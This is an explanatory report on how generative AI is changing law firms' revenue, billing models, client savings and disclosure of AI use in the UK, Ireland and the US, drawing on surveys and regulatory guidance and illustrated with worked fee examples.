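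Earlier growth is the hardest to account for, because successful firms seem to adopt AI sooner. Clio found in 2025 that growing firms, whose revenue had risen by more than 20% over four years, used its AI twice as much as stable or shrinking firms. Their revenue had doubled on average over those four years, much of which was before lawyers had generative AI tools. They had also hired more lawyers and automated more of their administration. Some of the 8.1% is therefore probably due to other differences between the firms, not to AI.

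Clio could test this by comparing how each firm's revenue changed after it started using the AI with the change over the same period at similar firms that started later. A better test would be to give the tools to a randomly chosen group of firms six months before the others.

Average revenue per responsible lawyer fell by 5% to 10% in firms of every size in 2024, when AI use in Clio's surveys rose from 19% to 79%. This is weak evidence that AI reduced revenue, because a few firms can change an average a lot and the median at the largest firms rose slightly. The 2024 data may also be incomplete, since Clio charts growth only up to 2023.

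### Fees and staffing in the UK and Ireland

British firms' fees are growing too. *SME firms focus on profit over turnover amid AI spending* (Rose, 2026) reports that Crowe's annual survey found revenue up 11–12% at both City and regional firms. Half the firms beat their own financial expectations for the year, and 79% had set aside money for AI. Crowe credited "strong pricing discipline" and healthy activity levels, which suggests that higher prices and more work both contributed.

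Those results make a collapse in hours at these firms very hard to believe. If revenue rose by 11% while hours fell by 44%, revenue per hour would have almost doubled in a year (1.11 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.98). If hours fell by 10%, it would have risen by 23%, which is more plausible but still a lot for one year. Fixed fees make smaller falls harder to rule out, because they stay the same when hours fall.

Crowe spoke to only 39 firms, with turnovers from £1.7m to £69m. The smallest had more than four times the turnover of the £400,000 firms that the Solicitors Regulation Authority counted as small. A sole practitioner's results for the year could be very different.

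Clio's April study covers smaller firms as well, but its published summaries contain no utilisation rate for the UK and Ireland. Clio presumably holds time records for its customers there and could calculate one. It says on its web page that revenue is growing and that legal professionals are working longer hours than they signed up for, but it gives no figures for either claim, so they don't show whether billable hours rose.

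Law firms don't appear to be cutting many staff yet. In Clio's October report on the American market, firms whose headcount had changed were more likely to have grown than shrunk, and Eriksson wrote that the numbers of associates and paralegals had not fallen much. Clio also cites a record 93% employment rate for 2024 American law graduates, although they were looking for jobs before most of the current AI tools existed.

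In Britain, many of the firms in Crowe's survey were adding partners and investing in senior staff. Profits grew by 12% in the City and 6% in the regions, but regional firms struggled to increase profit per partner because they were sharing profits among more partners. Rose reported that rising staff costs put more pressure on margins than anything else, and 88% of firms were considering pay rises of no more than 5%. Such firms have good reason to see how much work they can do with the people they already have.

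Any effect on jobs might therefore appear first in recruitment. A small-firm lawyer in Missouri told Clio that if AI doubled his productivity, "I don't have to hire anybody else, ever." If many firms thought the same way, they could hire fewer trainees for several years without making anyone redundant.

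## How are firms changing the way they charge?

Law firms in the UK and Ireland seem to handle about half their matters at a fixed price, but many of those arrangements predate AI, and hourly work probably still brings in most of the revenue. Several new firms built around AI have charged fixed fees from the start. At established firms, there is much more evidence that people expect pricing to change than that it has changed.

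### What a faster matter earns

Suppose a solicitor spends ten hours on a matter and her firm charges £200 an hour, so the client pays £2,000. Each hour costs the firm £100 in salary, rent and software, so its margin (what is left after those costs) is £1,000. AI then cuts the work by 44%, to 5.6 hours.

| How the firm charges | Hours | Client pays | Firm's costs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 an hour, before AI | 10 | £2,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
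| £200 an hour | 5.6 | £1,120 | £560 | £560 |
| £357 an hour | 5.6 | £2,000 | £560 | £1,440 |
| Fixed fee of £2,000 | 5.6 | £2,000 | £560 | £1,440 |
| Fixed fee of £1,600 | 5.6 | £1,600 | £560 | £1,040 |
| Fixed fee of £1,600, matter overruns | 20 | £1,600 | £2,000 | −£400 |

If the firm keeps billing £200 an hour, the client saves £880 and the firm loses nearly half its margin. With a fixed fee of £2,000, the client saves nothing and the firm's margin rises to £1,440. Any fixed fee between £1,560 and £2,000, such as £1,600, leaves both better off than before AI.

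To collect £2,000 by the hour, the firm would have to raise its rate to about £357. It could keep its £1,000 margin at a rate of £279, and the client would still pay less than before.

All of this assumes that the firm saves £100 for every hour it saves. At first it usually won't, because the solicitor draws the same salary whether or not she is busy. If the firm has no other work for her in the spare 4.4 hours, the matter still costs £1,000. The firm then makes £600 with the £1,600 fixed fee, or £120 if it bills by the hour. Either way, it makes less profit than it did before AI. A firm with plenty of clients can fill the spare hours with other matters. At £1,600 a matter, ten hours of work brings in about £2,860, compared with £2,000 by the hour.

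A firm that charges a fixed fee risks losing money when a matter overruns. A £1,600 fee covers the firm's costs for 16 hours. If the other side argues every point and the work takes 20 hours, the firm loses £400, whereas hourly billing would have earned it a margin of £2,000. Even occasional overruns can make fixed fees less profitable than hourly billing. If one matter in five takes 20 hours and the rest take 5.6, the firm's average margin per matter is £752 on the fixed fee and £848 by the hour. It would need to raise the fixed fee to about £1,700 for every client to make up the difference.

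Firms therefore need to know how long their matters take on average, including the bad ones. LexisNexis' *Law Firms Pivot Away from Billable Hour to Meet Shifting Client Demands* describes accurate, profitable pricing as a key barrier to alternative fees. The consultant Blane Prescott told Maloney (2026), in *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs*, that American firms often used to set fixed fees on gut feeling. (AFAs are alternative fee arrangements, the trade's name for anything other than a plain hourly bill.)

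### What 53% of matters means in money

In Clio's April figures, 53% of matters were on fixed or flat fees and 32% were on hourly billing. These are the best figures available for the region, but they don't show how much money each type of billing brings in.

If 53 fixed-fee matters brought in £1,000 each and 32 hourly matters brought in £5,000 each, the fixed fees would come to £53,000 and the hourly bills to £160,000, about three-quarters of the total. With the same number of each, hourly work would bring in more than fixed-fee work as long as the average hourly matter was worth more than about 1.7 times the average fixed-fee matter.

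A gap of that size seems very likely, since firms tend to fix prices for small, routine work and charge by the hour for large disputes. In June 2026, LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* described UK legal spending as still mostly hourly, with a sizeable minority on fixed or value-based fees. Hourly billing is more dominant in the US, where 90% of the money spent on law firms goes through standard hourly arrangements, according to a Thomson Reuters finding quoted in Jia's *Beyond the Billable Hour*.

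The 53% also comes from a survey, so it probably reflects what respondents believed about their firms' billing rather than a count of invoices. The figure could depend heavily on how Clio combined the answers. If a conveyancer opens 200 fixed-fee matters in a year and a commercial litigator opens ten hourly ones, averaging their two answers gives 50% fixed fees, but counting their matters gives 95%.

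Fixed fees are now the most common billing method at mid-sized firms too, though only narrowly ahead of hourly billing, according to the Law Society's partner article on those firms.

### Fixed fees that came before AI

Clients were paying fixed fees for ordinary legal work long before lawyers had ChatGPT. The Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers' interests to the regulators in England and Wales, surveys people who have recently used a lawyer. In its first survey, in 2011, about 38% of transactions had a fixed fee, according to Legal Futures' *Use of fixed fees continues to rise*. By the time of that article, the share was 48%, and only 7% of consumers paid an hourly rate.

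The use of fixed fees varies widely by type of work. Legal Futures' *Clients charged fixed fees in almost half of all transactions, survey finds* puts their share at 71% for wills, 66% for conveyancing (the legal work of buying and selling property) and 55% for immigration. A solicitor who has handled hundreds of house purchases knows roughly how long the next one will take, which makes a fixed fee easier to set. Family law changed fastest in that survey, with fixed fees rising from one case in ten to almost half.

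In 2025, the Panel found that 57% of consumers' bills were fixed, up from 48% in the earlier survey, and 10% were hourly, the Law Gazette reported. AI can have caused at most those nine points of growth in fixed fees, which were already spreading without it. The share billed hourly did not fall. The Panel surveys only individuals, while Clio's figure covers every kind of matter, so billing may have changed differently for business clients.

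Civil court rules in England and Wales also encourage fixed prices. The loser of a lawsuit usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, and for many claims the rules set the amount in advance, based on the claim's value, its complexity and the stage it has reached. Since October 2023 these fixed recoverable costs have covered most claims worth up to £100,000. The rules don't limit what solicitors may charge their own clients, but a client who wins has to pay anything above the fixed amount herself, so she has good reason to want a set price.

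So hourly billing may well have declined, as Clio says, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

### The alternatives to an hourly bill

The alternatives differ mainly in who pays when the work takes longer than expected.

A firm can limit its risk by fixing a price for each stage of a matter. In a lawsuit, it might quote separately for the first letter, the claim form, the witness statements and the trial. Each quote covers only work that the firm can reasonably foresee, and the client can stop after any stage. Staged fees suit disputes of moderate size and other work with recognisable stages. The drawback is that the client doesn't know how many stages there will be, only the price of the next one.

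Under a capped fee, the firm bills by the hour up to an agreed maximum. If our ten-hour matter had a cap of £2,000, the client would pay £1,120 if AI cut the work to 5.6 hours and £2,000 if it took 20 hours. This favours the client. The firm gives up the gain from working faster and still bears the cost of overruns, so it never earns more than it would without the cap. Caps make most sense when a nervous client wouldn't otherwise hire the firm, or when the length of the work is uncertain but has an obvious limit.

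Subscriptions suit clients who regularly need the same kind of help. Peacock (2026), in *‘The death of the billable hour’*, reported in October that Falcon, a new AI-based firm, planned to charge a flat €1,000 a month to review six contracts. That is about €167 a contract, which would buy roughly 36 minutes of a lawyer's time at the Irish rate of €280 an hour. The firm can't do much of the review by hand at that price. The limit of six also protects it from clients who would otherwise send every contract they have.

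Payment by result ties the fee to the outcome, as in the "no win, no fee" agreements common in injury claims. It works where success is easy to define and produces money to pay the lawyer. Suppose each case costs a firm £1,000 to run. If the firm wins three in four, it must collect £1,333 from each win to break even. If AI cut the cost to £560, the firm could charge the same fee and break even while winning 42% of its cases. AI could therefore lead firms to accept claims they now turn away. Clients on these agreements are less satisfied than others, according to Legal Futures' *Most consumers think they should keep interest from client accounts* (2026), although the fee may not be the cause.

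Value-based pricing sets the fee according to what the work is worth to the client. An hour's advice that saves a £10m deal might cost far more than ten hours of routine drafting. But client and lawyer may disagree about the value, particularly when the lawyer has prevented a dispute. If they agree a price in advance, it is often hard to distinguish from a fixed fee.

A firm can also keep hourly billing and raise its rates. This suits specialists whose clients care much more about the answer than about the bill. According to Thomson Reuters, many American firms were already raising rates in 2025 at more than twice the 3% rate of inflation. But even at 6% a year, a £200 rate would take ten years to reach the £357 that our firm needs, and the firm's costs would have risen by then. Few clients would accept a much faster increase.

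### Adam Benedict and the new AI-based firms

Clio's *What If Legal Pricing Reflected Value, Not Time?* (2026) presents Adam Benedict, a small firm in the City of London, as a model for other firms. Adam Creasey and Benedict Cressey founded it in 2023. It offers clients fixed fees, capped fees, value-based prices, a subscription, or hourly rates where those suit the work. The subscription, called a membership, also includes seminars, speaking events and introductions to other people in the firm's network. Cressey says more and more potential clients ask straight away whether the firm does fixed fees.

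The firm has grown from two people to 12 and increased its number of clients by 150% in two years. Clio credits the firm's pricing and its use of Clio's own software. But fast percentage growth is easier for a young firm that starts with few clients, and the founders' reputation in construction law could explain much of the demand. Clio doesn't say how much of the firm's income comes from each kind of fee. Creasey describes the firm as still "steering" away from hourly rates, so it presumably earns some of its money from them.

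Conclusive Legal goes further and publishes its prices. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reported that the firm launched in November 2026 as one of a few AI-based firms that the Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates. AI produces the first drafts, and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. The firm lists a price for each stage of cases on the fast track and the intermediate track, the two court procedures for simpler claims of up to £100,000. It quotes an individual fixed price for larger or more complex claims.

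| What the client buys | Fast track | Intermediate track |
|---|---|---|
| Letter before action and a 30-minute call | £795 | £1,195 |
| Starter pack: three letters, claim form, particulars of claim and two 90-minute calls | £2,750 | £3,950 |

The homeowner with the unfinished £15,000 kitchen would be on the fast track. In the invented example, her solicitor used AI and spent 4.7 hours on the work up to and including the letter to the builder. At £200 an hour, that would cost £940. Without AI, the same work took eight hours and would have cost £1,600. So £795 is cheap but believable, particularly as the call it includes lasts only half an hour.

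A typical intermediate-track case that goes to trial, with two witness statements and an expert, would cost £12,265 plus the barrister's fee, court fees and other expenses. At £200 an hour, that covers about 61 hours of a solicitor's time. The firm will need most of its cases to settle early or run smoothly. It has only just opened, so nobody knows yet whether they will.

Conclusive also reviews documents, charging £295 for up to ten pages and £100 for every further five, so a 30-page contract costs £695. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, told Legal Futures that the system found all but one of 152 problems planted in a test document. She also said there was "no room" for hallucinations because the AI works only from a controlled set of sources. Lawyers' recent record in court doesn't justify that much confidence, though she does expect solicitors to check the system's work meticulously.

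Fixed fees remove the temptation to work slowly but create one to work carelessly, so it becomes more important to watch that checking. A firm that bills by the hour is paid for checking, while a firm on a fixed fee only bears the cost. In the kitchen dispute, checking took 3.1 hours, so a firm with costs of £100 an hour could add £310 to its margin by skipping it. Most firms won't, if only because an error could cost them much more.

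Kyra Law, which sells to businesses, charges only fixed fees and says they are well under half of what a traditional firm would charge. It took its first clients in April and by November had more than 150, with over £1m of annualised revenue, according to Rose (2026), in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*. Co-founder Joey Irwin described a company that had to complete a £1.5m fundraising by the end of the month. He said other firms quoted £30,000 and eight weeks, while Kyra quoted £10,000 and could meet the deadline.

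Cutting hours by 44% would reduce a £30,000 bill to £16,800, which would explain only part of that difference. Kyra also uses AI for invoicing, identity checks and most other administration, has no partners to share its profits, and specialises in similar, routine deals. It isn't currently regulated as a law firm, which probably lowers its costs too. Businesses in England and Wales can give legal advice without such regulation, but they can't conduct lawsuits for clients. Irwin also chose an example that makes his firm look good.

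These firms don't have to persuade partners to give up a profitable way of charging, or retrain people who have spent 20 years filling in timesheets. But they are still tiny. In November, Kyra employed three full-time solicitors and one part-time, with three more due to join.

### How many established firms have changed

In the autumn of 2024, nearly 40% of private practice lawyers surveyed in the UK and Ireland expected to adjust their billing because of AI, more than double the share at the start of that year, according to Law360's *More Law Firms To Review Billing Methods As AI Use Soars*. But only 17% thought AI would lead firms to abandon the billable hour, while 40% thought it would stay and 42% weren't sure.

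LexisNexis' *Two-thirds of UK Lawyers Now Use AI, Yet Firm Culture Slows Progress* reports that 47% of respondents agreed AI would transform how firms bill, up from 40% earlier in 2025. The share was 55% among law firm leaders, who can change how their firms bill. However, a lawyer could agree with that statement without expecting her own firm to change soon.

Fixed fees by matter were the most common alternative to hourly billing in the same survey, at 69%, followed by retainers (regular payments for continuing access to a lawyer) at 44% and flat fees at 31%, according to Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis report*. These figures measure which alternatives firms offer, not how much they use them. A firm that writes wills for a fixed price and bills everything else by the hour would count towards the 69%.

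The way lawyers use the time AI saves them suggests that hourly billing is still firmly established. In private practice, 56% told LexisNexis they had used that time to do more billable work. Associates, the salaried lawyers below partner, put more billable hours ahead of a better work-life balance.

Clio's American research is more useful because it covers what firms have done. *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI* found that 86% of solo firms and 78% of small firms had made no pricing changes in response to AI, compared with 51% of mid-market firms and 46% of the largest. Some of the small firms may have had little to change, since they already charged flat fees for some or all of their work. "Pricing changes" could also include higher hourly rates, so among the largest firms, the 54% that made changes haven't necessarily moved away from hourly billing.

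The longer trend in that research is slow. According to Law360, the share billing only by the hour fell from 55% to 50% among American solo practitioners and from 53% to 43% among small firms between 2019 and the 2026 report. Part of that fall must have come before generative AI. If the share of solo practitioners keeps falling by five points every seven years or so, it would take another 70 years to reach zero.

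Clio's April press release gives no equivalent figures for the UK and Ireland. Law360's *UK Law Firms See AI Gains But Few Turn Them Into Profit* reports on research by the accountants PwC, in which almost two-thirds of the UK's top 100 firms had implemented AI but fewer than one in ten reported financial benefits. Hourly billing could be the reason so few reported benefits, or the firms may not have saved much time yet.

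The most prominent change so far came in November from Baker McKenzie, one of the world's largest law firms. It has begun charging clients under a value-based model and intends to stop using hourly rates by default, according to *WSJ* (Speck, 2026), a blog post about a Wall Street Journal report. "The hourly rate isn't the right metric," its global chair, Sunny Mann, told the newspaper. Mann expects AI to increase the speed and volume of deals, which would let the firm earn more from the time it saves. Clients who prefer an hourly bill may still be able to get one, since a default can allow exceptions.

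Other large firms will probably watch what happens to Baker McKenzie's profits before they follow. They also have clients to consider. General counsel (the heads of companies' in-house legal teams) have warned that firms which keep the savings from AI risk losing work, according to Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026).

### Why the billable hour may survive

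People have been predicting the end of the billable hour for decades. In *AI*, an article in New Law Journal, McDougall writes that he would be glad to see it go, partly because its demands have kept women from becoming senior partners. But he says its end always seems near and never comes.

Large lawsuits are the hardest work to price in advance, because the opponent and the judge help decide how long they last. Suppose a case is equally likely to take 50, 100 or 300 hours. The average is 150, so a firm charging £200 an hour might offer a fixed fee of £30,000. A client who expects an early settlement would rather pay by the hour, since 50 hours would cost £10,000, while one who expects a long fight would take the fixed fee. If only clients with 300-hour cases choose it, and each hour costs the firm £100, the firm makes no profit. If it then raises the fixed fee to £60,000, even those clients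 would pay no less than they would by the hour.

AI can make drafting faster, but it can't stop an opponent from disputing everything, and it might even make doing so cheaper. It could help firms estimate how long a case will take by showing them how long hundreds of earlier cases took, but an average doesn't protect a firm from clients who know more about their own dispute than the firm does.

Many lawyers therefore expect a mixture of hourly and other fees. A contributor to Swiss Arbitration's *The price of anticipated efficiency* expects that when private tribunals hear international business disputes, routine stages will move to fixed or capped fees while complex advocacy stays hourly. LexisNexis advises firms to use alternative fees for routine work with a clear end and to bill by the hour for urgent, consultative or continuing work. A lawyer who answers a client's questions every few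 days, for example, may have nothing obvious to charge for except her time.

Clients are also used to hourly billing. Prescott told Maloney that they often expressed interest in an alternative but then stayed with the familiar hourly price, although he has seen a definite shift towards fixed pricing in the past couple of years. A company's legal department can compare hourly rates across firms and check a bill line by line. With a fixed fee of £30,000, it has to judge whether the whole price is fair, and may have nothing to compare it with. Demand for alternatives can therefore grow faster than their use. The software company BigHand found that 47% of firms had seen more requests for alternatives, but Eric Wangler, its president for the legal market, said in ABA Journal's *Firms may have to embrace changes in billing methods to succeed* that it remained to be seen whether firms were using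 them more often.

Firms that stop charging by the hour still have reasons to record their time. They need the records to set fixed fees and to find out which ones lose money. In England and Wales, they may also need them in court. Where the rules don't fix the costs that a losing party pays, a judge decides what is reasonable, usually by looking at the hours the winner's lawyers spent and their hourly rates. Clients who think their own solicitors have overcharged them can also ask a court to assess the bill. Solicitors who kept no record of their time would find it much harder to defend the amount, so they may keep logging six-minute units even for clients they don't bill by the hour.

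## Do clients get the savings, and are they told that AI was used?

Clients don't seem to have gained much from AI so far. Some large companies are pressing their law firms for lower prices, but there is little sign that bills have fallen. Lawyers who charge by time should not bill for hours that AI saved, but those on a fixed fee can keep the whole saving. Solicitors in most of the UK and Ireland have no general duty to tell clients that they used AI, and very few clients remember their lawyer mentioning it.

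### Business clients

The clearest complaints have come from in-house lawyers at big companies. Legal Futures reported on a discussion in London in November 2026 at which James Kachel, general counsel of the catering company Compass Group, said its law firms had invested heavily in AI but its legal spending on recent acquisitions had not fallen far enough. Fiona Day, deputy general counsel of Lloyds Banking Group, said the bank now asks firms whether they use AI and what it saves. She also questioned how clients could keep paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of the cost.

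Kachel's "not far enough" is consistent with some fall in prices, but he gave no figures. All the speakers buy legal services and would like to pay less for them.

Total spending doesn't show whether clients are getting the savings, because spending can rise while prices fall. If a company pays 20% less for each deal but does 30% more deals, its legal bill goes up by 4%. In the Thomson Reuters survey of the UK market, 44% of buyers planned to spend more on international legal work in the coming year, but they could still be paying lower prices. Finding out would require comparing prices for the same kind of work before and after firms adopted AI, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the UK or Ireland.

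Clio was told by 71% of active AI users that AI cut the cost of each matter. They were describing a saving for the firm, whose fee earners had less drafting, research and administration to do. The client shares in that saving only if the firm bills by the hour at the same rate or lowers its fixed price.

Many firms would struggle to answer Day's question. Only 18% of law firm respondents told Thomson Reuters that their organisation tracks the return on its AI tools. On the client side, 12% of corporate legal departments track theirs.

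A client that can't negotiate a lower price can do the work itself. Harris-Davison reports that in HSBC's 2026 survey of 100 UK law firms, 60% said clients taking more work in-house was driving disruption, and almost three-quarters said the same of greater use of technology in legal work. These figures are law firms' opinions and don't measure how much work has moved. But companies seem to be preparing to do more in-house. 43% of UK general counsel told Thomson Reuters that technology and automation were a strategic priority, up from 25% in 2025.

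Suppose an in-house lawyer costs her employer £120,000 a year and works 1,600 hours. That is £75 an hour, far less than Day's £500 junior. She would have cost less before AI too, but the company needed enough work to keep her busy, and it still had to hire a firm when there was too much for her to handle. With AI she can handle more, and her employer keeps all the time she saves without arguing about a bill.

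### What firms say clients are paying for

Law firms reply that clients pay for judgement, and that hours were always a rough measure of it. Andrew Hogan, in a July 2026 article for the Law Society, tells an old story about a barrister called Smith, who worked through the night on a libel case and gave his opinion in one sentence. Hogan argues that the client paid for Smith's ability to see the point quickly. Simon Murray of the law firm DWF argues similarly in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “need to find new ways to charge” in AI world*. He wants lawyers to charge for the value they add, "whether that is £10,000 an hour" or a fixed fee, a monthly retainer or a share of the winnings.

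Clients accept part of this argument. Kachel said that there would always be a market for premium specialist advice, and that "judgement is the differentiator". But the argument applies only to the part of the bill that pays for judgement. Pia Sarma, deputy general counsel of News UK, told the same London audience that she doesn't want to pay someone to sit in a meeting and then spend hours typing up notes. A firm that has charged the same hourly rate for typing as for advice can't credibly claim that it was always selling judgement.

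Firms have a better argument for keeping part of the savings, which is that they remain responsible for the work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) holds solicitors accountable for all their work, whether or not they prepared it with AI. If AI cuts the hours on a £10m deal by 44%, a mistake in the contract would still do the same damage, and the firm would be just as liable for it. It therefore seems fair for the price to fall by less than the hours.

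Firms also have to pay for the tools and the checking. Basic software costs little (LEAP's €140 a month is about the price of half a billable hour), though specialist platforms can cost much more. Checking is probably the larger expense. In the kitchen dispute, AI saved 6.4 hours before checking, worth £1,280 at £200 an hour, but checking reduced the saving to 3.3 hours, worth £660. A client who has seen a chatbot write a letter in seconds is likely to expect the full £1,280 and may think the firm is cheating if it offers £660.

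Training is harder to put a price on. Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by doing routine work, which clients have paid for by the hour. The in-house lawyers in London acknowledged that juniors would find it harder to develop judgement without this work. Sarma suggested lending more juniors to clients so that they learn how a business works. That might help, but if clients stop paying for routine work, firms will have to pay more of the cost of training lawyers whose judgement those clients will later want.

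### Private clients

The homeowner with the unfinished kitchen has far less bargaining power than Lloyds. She may hire a solicitor only a few times in her life, so she has no old bills to compare, and firms don't have to set out their prices on a standard form.

Private clients also don't choose mainly on price. Nicholl reported that in Clio's survey of the public, reputation was the top priority when choosing a lawyer, at 48%, while 25% said fixed or flat fees influenced their choice. The other three-quarters may still care a great deal about the total cost without minding how the firm calculates it. But a firm with a good local reputation is under little pressure to cut its prices when its costs fall.

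In England and Wales, clients can at least compare some prices online. The SRA's Transparency Rules require firms to publish what they charge, what the price includes, and the key stages and likely timescales. *Services A-Z Pricing*, a page by the law firm Kingsley Napley, explains that the rules cover only certain services. They apply to house purchases, for example, but not to a homeowner's dispute with her builder.

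Most private clients pay a fixed fee, so a ban on billing for saved hours does not lower their fees. They will pay less only if firms compete on price, which is most likely in conveyancing, where firms publish their prices and the work is much the same everywhere.

Clients can also save money by using AI instead of hiring a lawyer. Rose (2026), in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*, reports that 39% of 2,000 people polled for the comparison website Uswitch said they might take a legal question to AI rather than to a solicitor. The main reasons were speed (43%), availability at any hour (42%) and cost (41%), while 18% didn't trust professionals to always have their interests at heart.

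The 39% said only that they would consider asking AI for legal advice, and many legal questions are ones that nobody would have paid a solicitor to answer, so the figure doesn't measure lost business. AI could even bring solicitors work if people use it and discover claims they didn't know they had. But nearly a quarter of those who had asked AI for advice of any kind said that the advice was mistaken and caused them a real problem.

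The homeowner could ask a free chatbot to explain the Consumer Rights Act and draft a letter to her builder, saving the £940 her solicitor would charge for the work up to that point. But if the letter accidentally conceded half her claim, she would have no firm to sue or regulator to complain to.

AI may also help private clients challenge a lawyer they have already hired. *Unhappy clients turning to AI* (Rose, 2026) describes a survey of 2,196 adults commissioned by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. Of the 22% who had made or considered a complaint about any regulated service, 54% had used AI to help. Among those who used it to decide whether to complain, 47% said it influenced them not to and 32% said it influenced them to go ahead. A chatbot can explain an itemised bill, but it cannot verify that the solicitor worked the hours listed.

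### May a lawyer bill for hours that AI saved?

Lawyers who charge by time may not bill for time that AI saved them. The plainest official statement of this is in the Legal Aid Agency's *Using Artificial Intelligence*. The agency, which pays for publicly funded legal work in England and Wales, tells firms that their bills must reflect the work they did. They may not claim the time a solicitor would have spent on something that AI did instead.

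The agency also explains how to charge for checking. A solicitor who uses AI to summarise documents can claim a reasonable time for reading the summary and verifying it against the originals, but not for reviewing the documents as if she had no summary. Legal aid wouldn't cover the kitchen dispute, but its figures can illustrate the rule. The documents took three hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it, including the checking, so she could claim 1.5 hours. If the summary was so poor that checking it took four hours, the agency would not consider that a reasonable use of her time, and she might not be paid for all of it.

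These rules bind only firms doing legal aid work. In October, the Law Society gave solicitors the same advice about other clients. The SRA did not cover billing in its August warning notice on AI, but it did remind solicitors of their duty not to mislead clients. Charging for five hours of work that took one would surely be misleading. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 likewise requires lawyers who bill by the hour to bill for their actual time, according to 2Civility's *Clio 2024 Legal Trends Report Identifies AI, Alternative Billing Structures* (2024).

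The rule is hard to enforce because a bill that lists three hours for "considering documents" looks the same whether the solicitor read every page or skimmed an AI summary. Few clients would think to question it unless they knew the solicitor had used AI.

It also limits only the hours, so the firm can still ask for a higher rate. Irish Legal News' *Time and hourly rate must be taken into account* reports that Michael Twomey, an Irish High Court judge, said people can agree to pay their own lawyers whatever they see fit per hour. But when the court decides what a losing opponent has to pay towards those costs, it considers both the time and the rate.

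### The disclosure gap

Clio found that 81% of firms say they tell clients about AI at least occasionally, but only 7% of clients recall a lawyer volunteering that information. The Law Society Gazette concluded that clients are usually unaware that their lawyers use AI. That is probably true, but the two percentages don't prove it, and the 74-point gap doesn't measure how much firms are hiding.

Firms and clients were answering different questions. A firm that mentioned AI to one client last year can truthfully say that it does so occasionally. Clients were answering about their own case, which may not have involved AI at all. Clio reports that 70% of legal professionals had taken up AI within the past year, so someone who bought a house in 2023 probably had no AI use to be told about. Other clients may have forgotten being told, or never read the paragraph about AI in a long letter of terms.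 The 7% also leaves out anyone who found out by asking.

Two made-up groups of 100 clients show how little the 7% reveals about what firms do.

| | Firms that often tell clients | Firms that rarely tell clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 100 |
| Clients whose matter involved AI | 40 | 80 |
| Clients whose lawyer mentioned it | 20 | 8 |
| Clients who remember | 7 | 7 |

Lawyers in one group might tell half of the clients they should about their use of AI, and most of those clients might then forget. Lawyers in a second group might tell one in ten. Clio's question would give the same answer for both groups. To tell them apart, researchers could take matters in which a firm knows it used AI, check whether what the firm sent the client disclosed this, and then ask the client whether they were told.

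Only 72% of firms in the same survey allow AI, so it would be strange if 81% of all firms told clients that they use it. Clio may have put the disclosure question only to firms that allow AI, in which case about 58% of all firms (81% of 72%) at least occasionally tell clients.

Clio also found that 79% of the public think lawyers should disclose their use of AI. I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figure, because most people will say yes to being told something when there's no downside. A client might be happy for her solicitor to use AI and still want to know about it before she pays the bill. In Clio's 2024 American survey, 70% of clients either preferred a firm that used AI or had no preference, as 2Civility reported.

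### Do lawyers have to tell clients?

In England and Wales, the SRA's code requires solicitors to ensure that clients can make informed decisions about "how their matter will be handled", as quoted in the Association of Costs Lawyers' *SRA Code of Conduct*. Solicitors must also give clients the best possible information about pricing, both when the client hires them and, where appropriate, as the matter goes on. Solicitors Journal's *Legal services* places this duty in paragraph 8.7 of the code.

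The code doesn't mention AI there, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether using it counts as part of how they handle a matter. Clients don't expect to be told that their solicitor uses a word processor. But clients who think their solicitor read all 200 pages of their emails might make different decisions if they knew the solicitor had read an AI summary and checked only the important emails.

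The SRA has not settled whether solicitors must tell clients that they used AI. Its *Compliance tips for solicitors regarding the use of AI and technology* tells firms always to make clear when clients are dealing directly with AI, such as a website chatbot, but this doesn't cover a solicitor who uses AI in the background. The Law Society noted in September 2025 that the SRA had no specific guidance on disclosing generative AI to clients, and the August 2026 warning notice added no duty to disclose it. The Law Society advises solicitors to agree with clients whether and how they will use generative AI.

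The Law Society of Scotland's *Guide to Generative AI* comes closest to linking disclosure with money. Solicitors don't have to tell clients about AI just because they use it for research or drafting, provided that no confidential or personal information goes into the tool and the client's terms of engagement don't require disclosure. But they should tell clients, "as a matter of fairness", when AI materially affects the cost of the service. Fees must also be fair and reasonable. A Scottish firm whose hours on a matter fell by 44% would find it hard to argue that the effect on cost was immaterial, even if it charged a fixed fee.

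The guide also tells firms that, to comply with data protection law, they should inform clients whose personal data they process with AI. That could apply to many matters, since most clients' files contain a lot of personal data. A line in a privacy notice might well be enough, which would be another reason so few clients remember being told.

The Law Society of Northern Ireland launched guidance on the responsible use of AI this year. Its announcement says the guidance will help with professional obligations but doesn't mention fees or disclosure of AI use, so the Society's position on both is unclear. Northern Ireland's general rules on costs information have not been traced.

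**Ireland.** Section 150 of the *Legal Services Regulation Act 2015*, in the Law Reform Commission's text, requires a lawyer who takes on a client to give written notice of the costs or, if that isn't practicable yet, of how they will be calculated. The LSRA's *Your Legal Costs Duties* adds that a lawyer must send a new notice on learning of anything likely to make the costs significantly higher. Because that duty concerns increases, it wouldn't require a firm to write to a client when AI had made the work cheaper. Section 152 of the Act requires a bill when the work is finished, with a summary of the services and an itemised statement of the charges.

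The Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compare AI to a firm's IT maintenance. Solicitors don't have to bring up either with clients unless the EU's AI Act or another rule requires it, though they should consider mentioning AI in their letter of terms. The Society may have become stricter since then. Its *AI Safe Use Patterns Guide* (2026) sets out disclosure rules for each area of practice and tells solicitors to review them every time.

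After a Court of Appeal decision, Irish lawyers now appear to have to tell the court and the other parties when they have used AI for research, according to Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI*. This protects the court from false citations but doesn't explain the client's bill. Litigants may therefore hear about AI from the other side before they hear about it from their own solicitor.

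Clients can get around most of these gaps by asking. The Irish guidelines make an exception for clients who specifically ask, and a solicitor in England and Wales who falsely denied using AI would breach the duty not to mislead. Lloyds asks its law firms whether they use AI and how much it takes off the price, and the homeowner could ask her solicitor the same questions.
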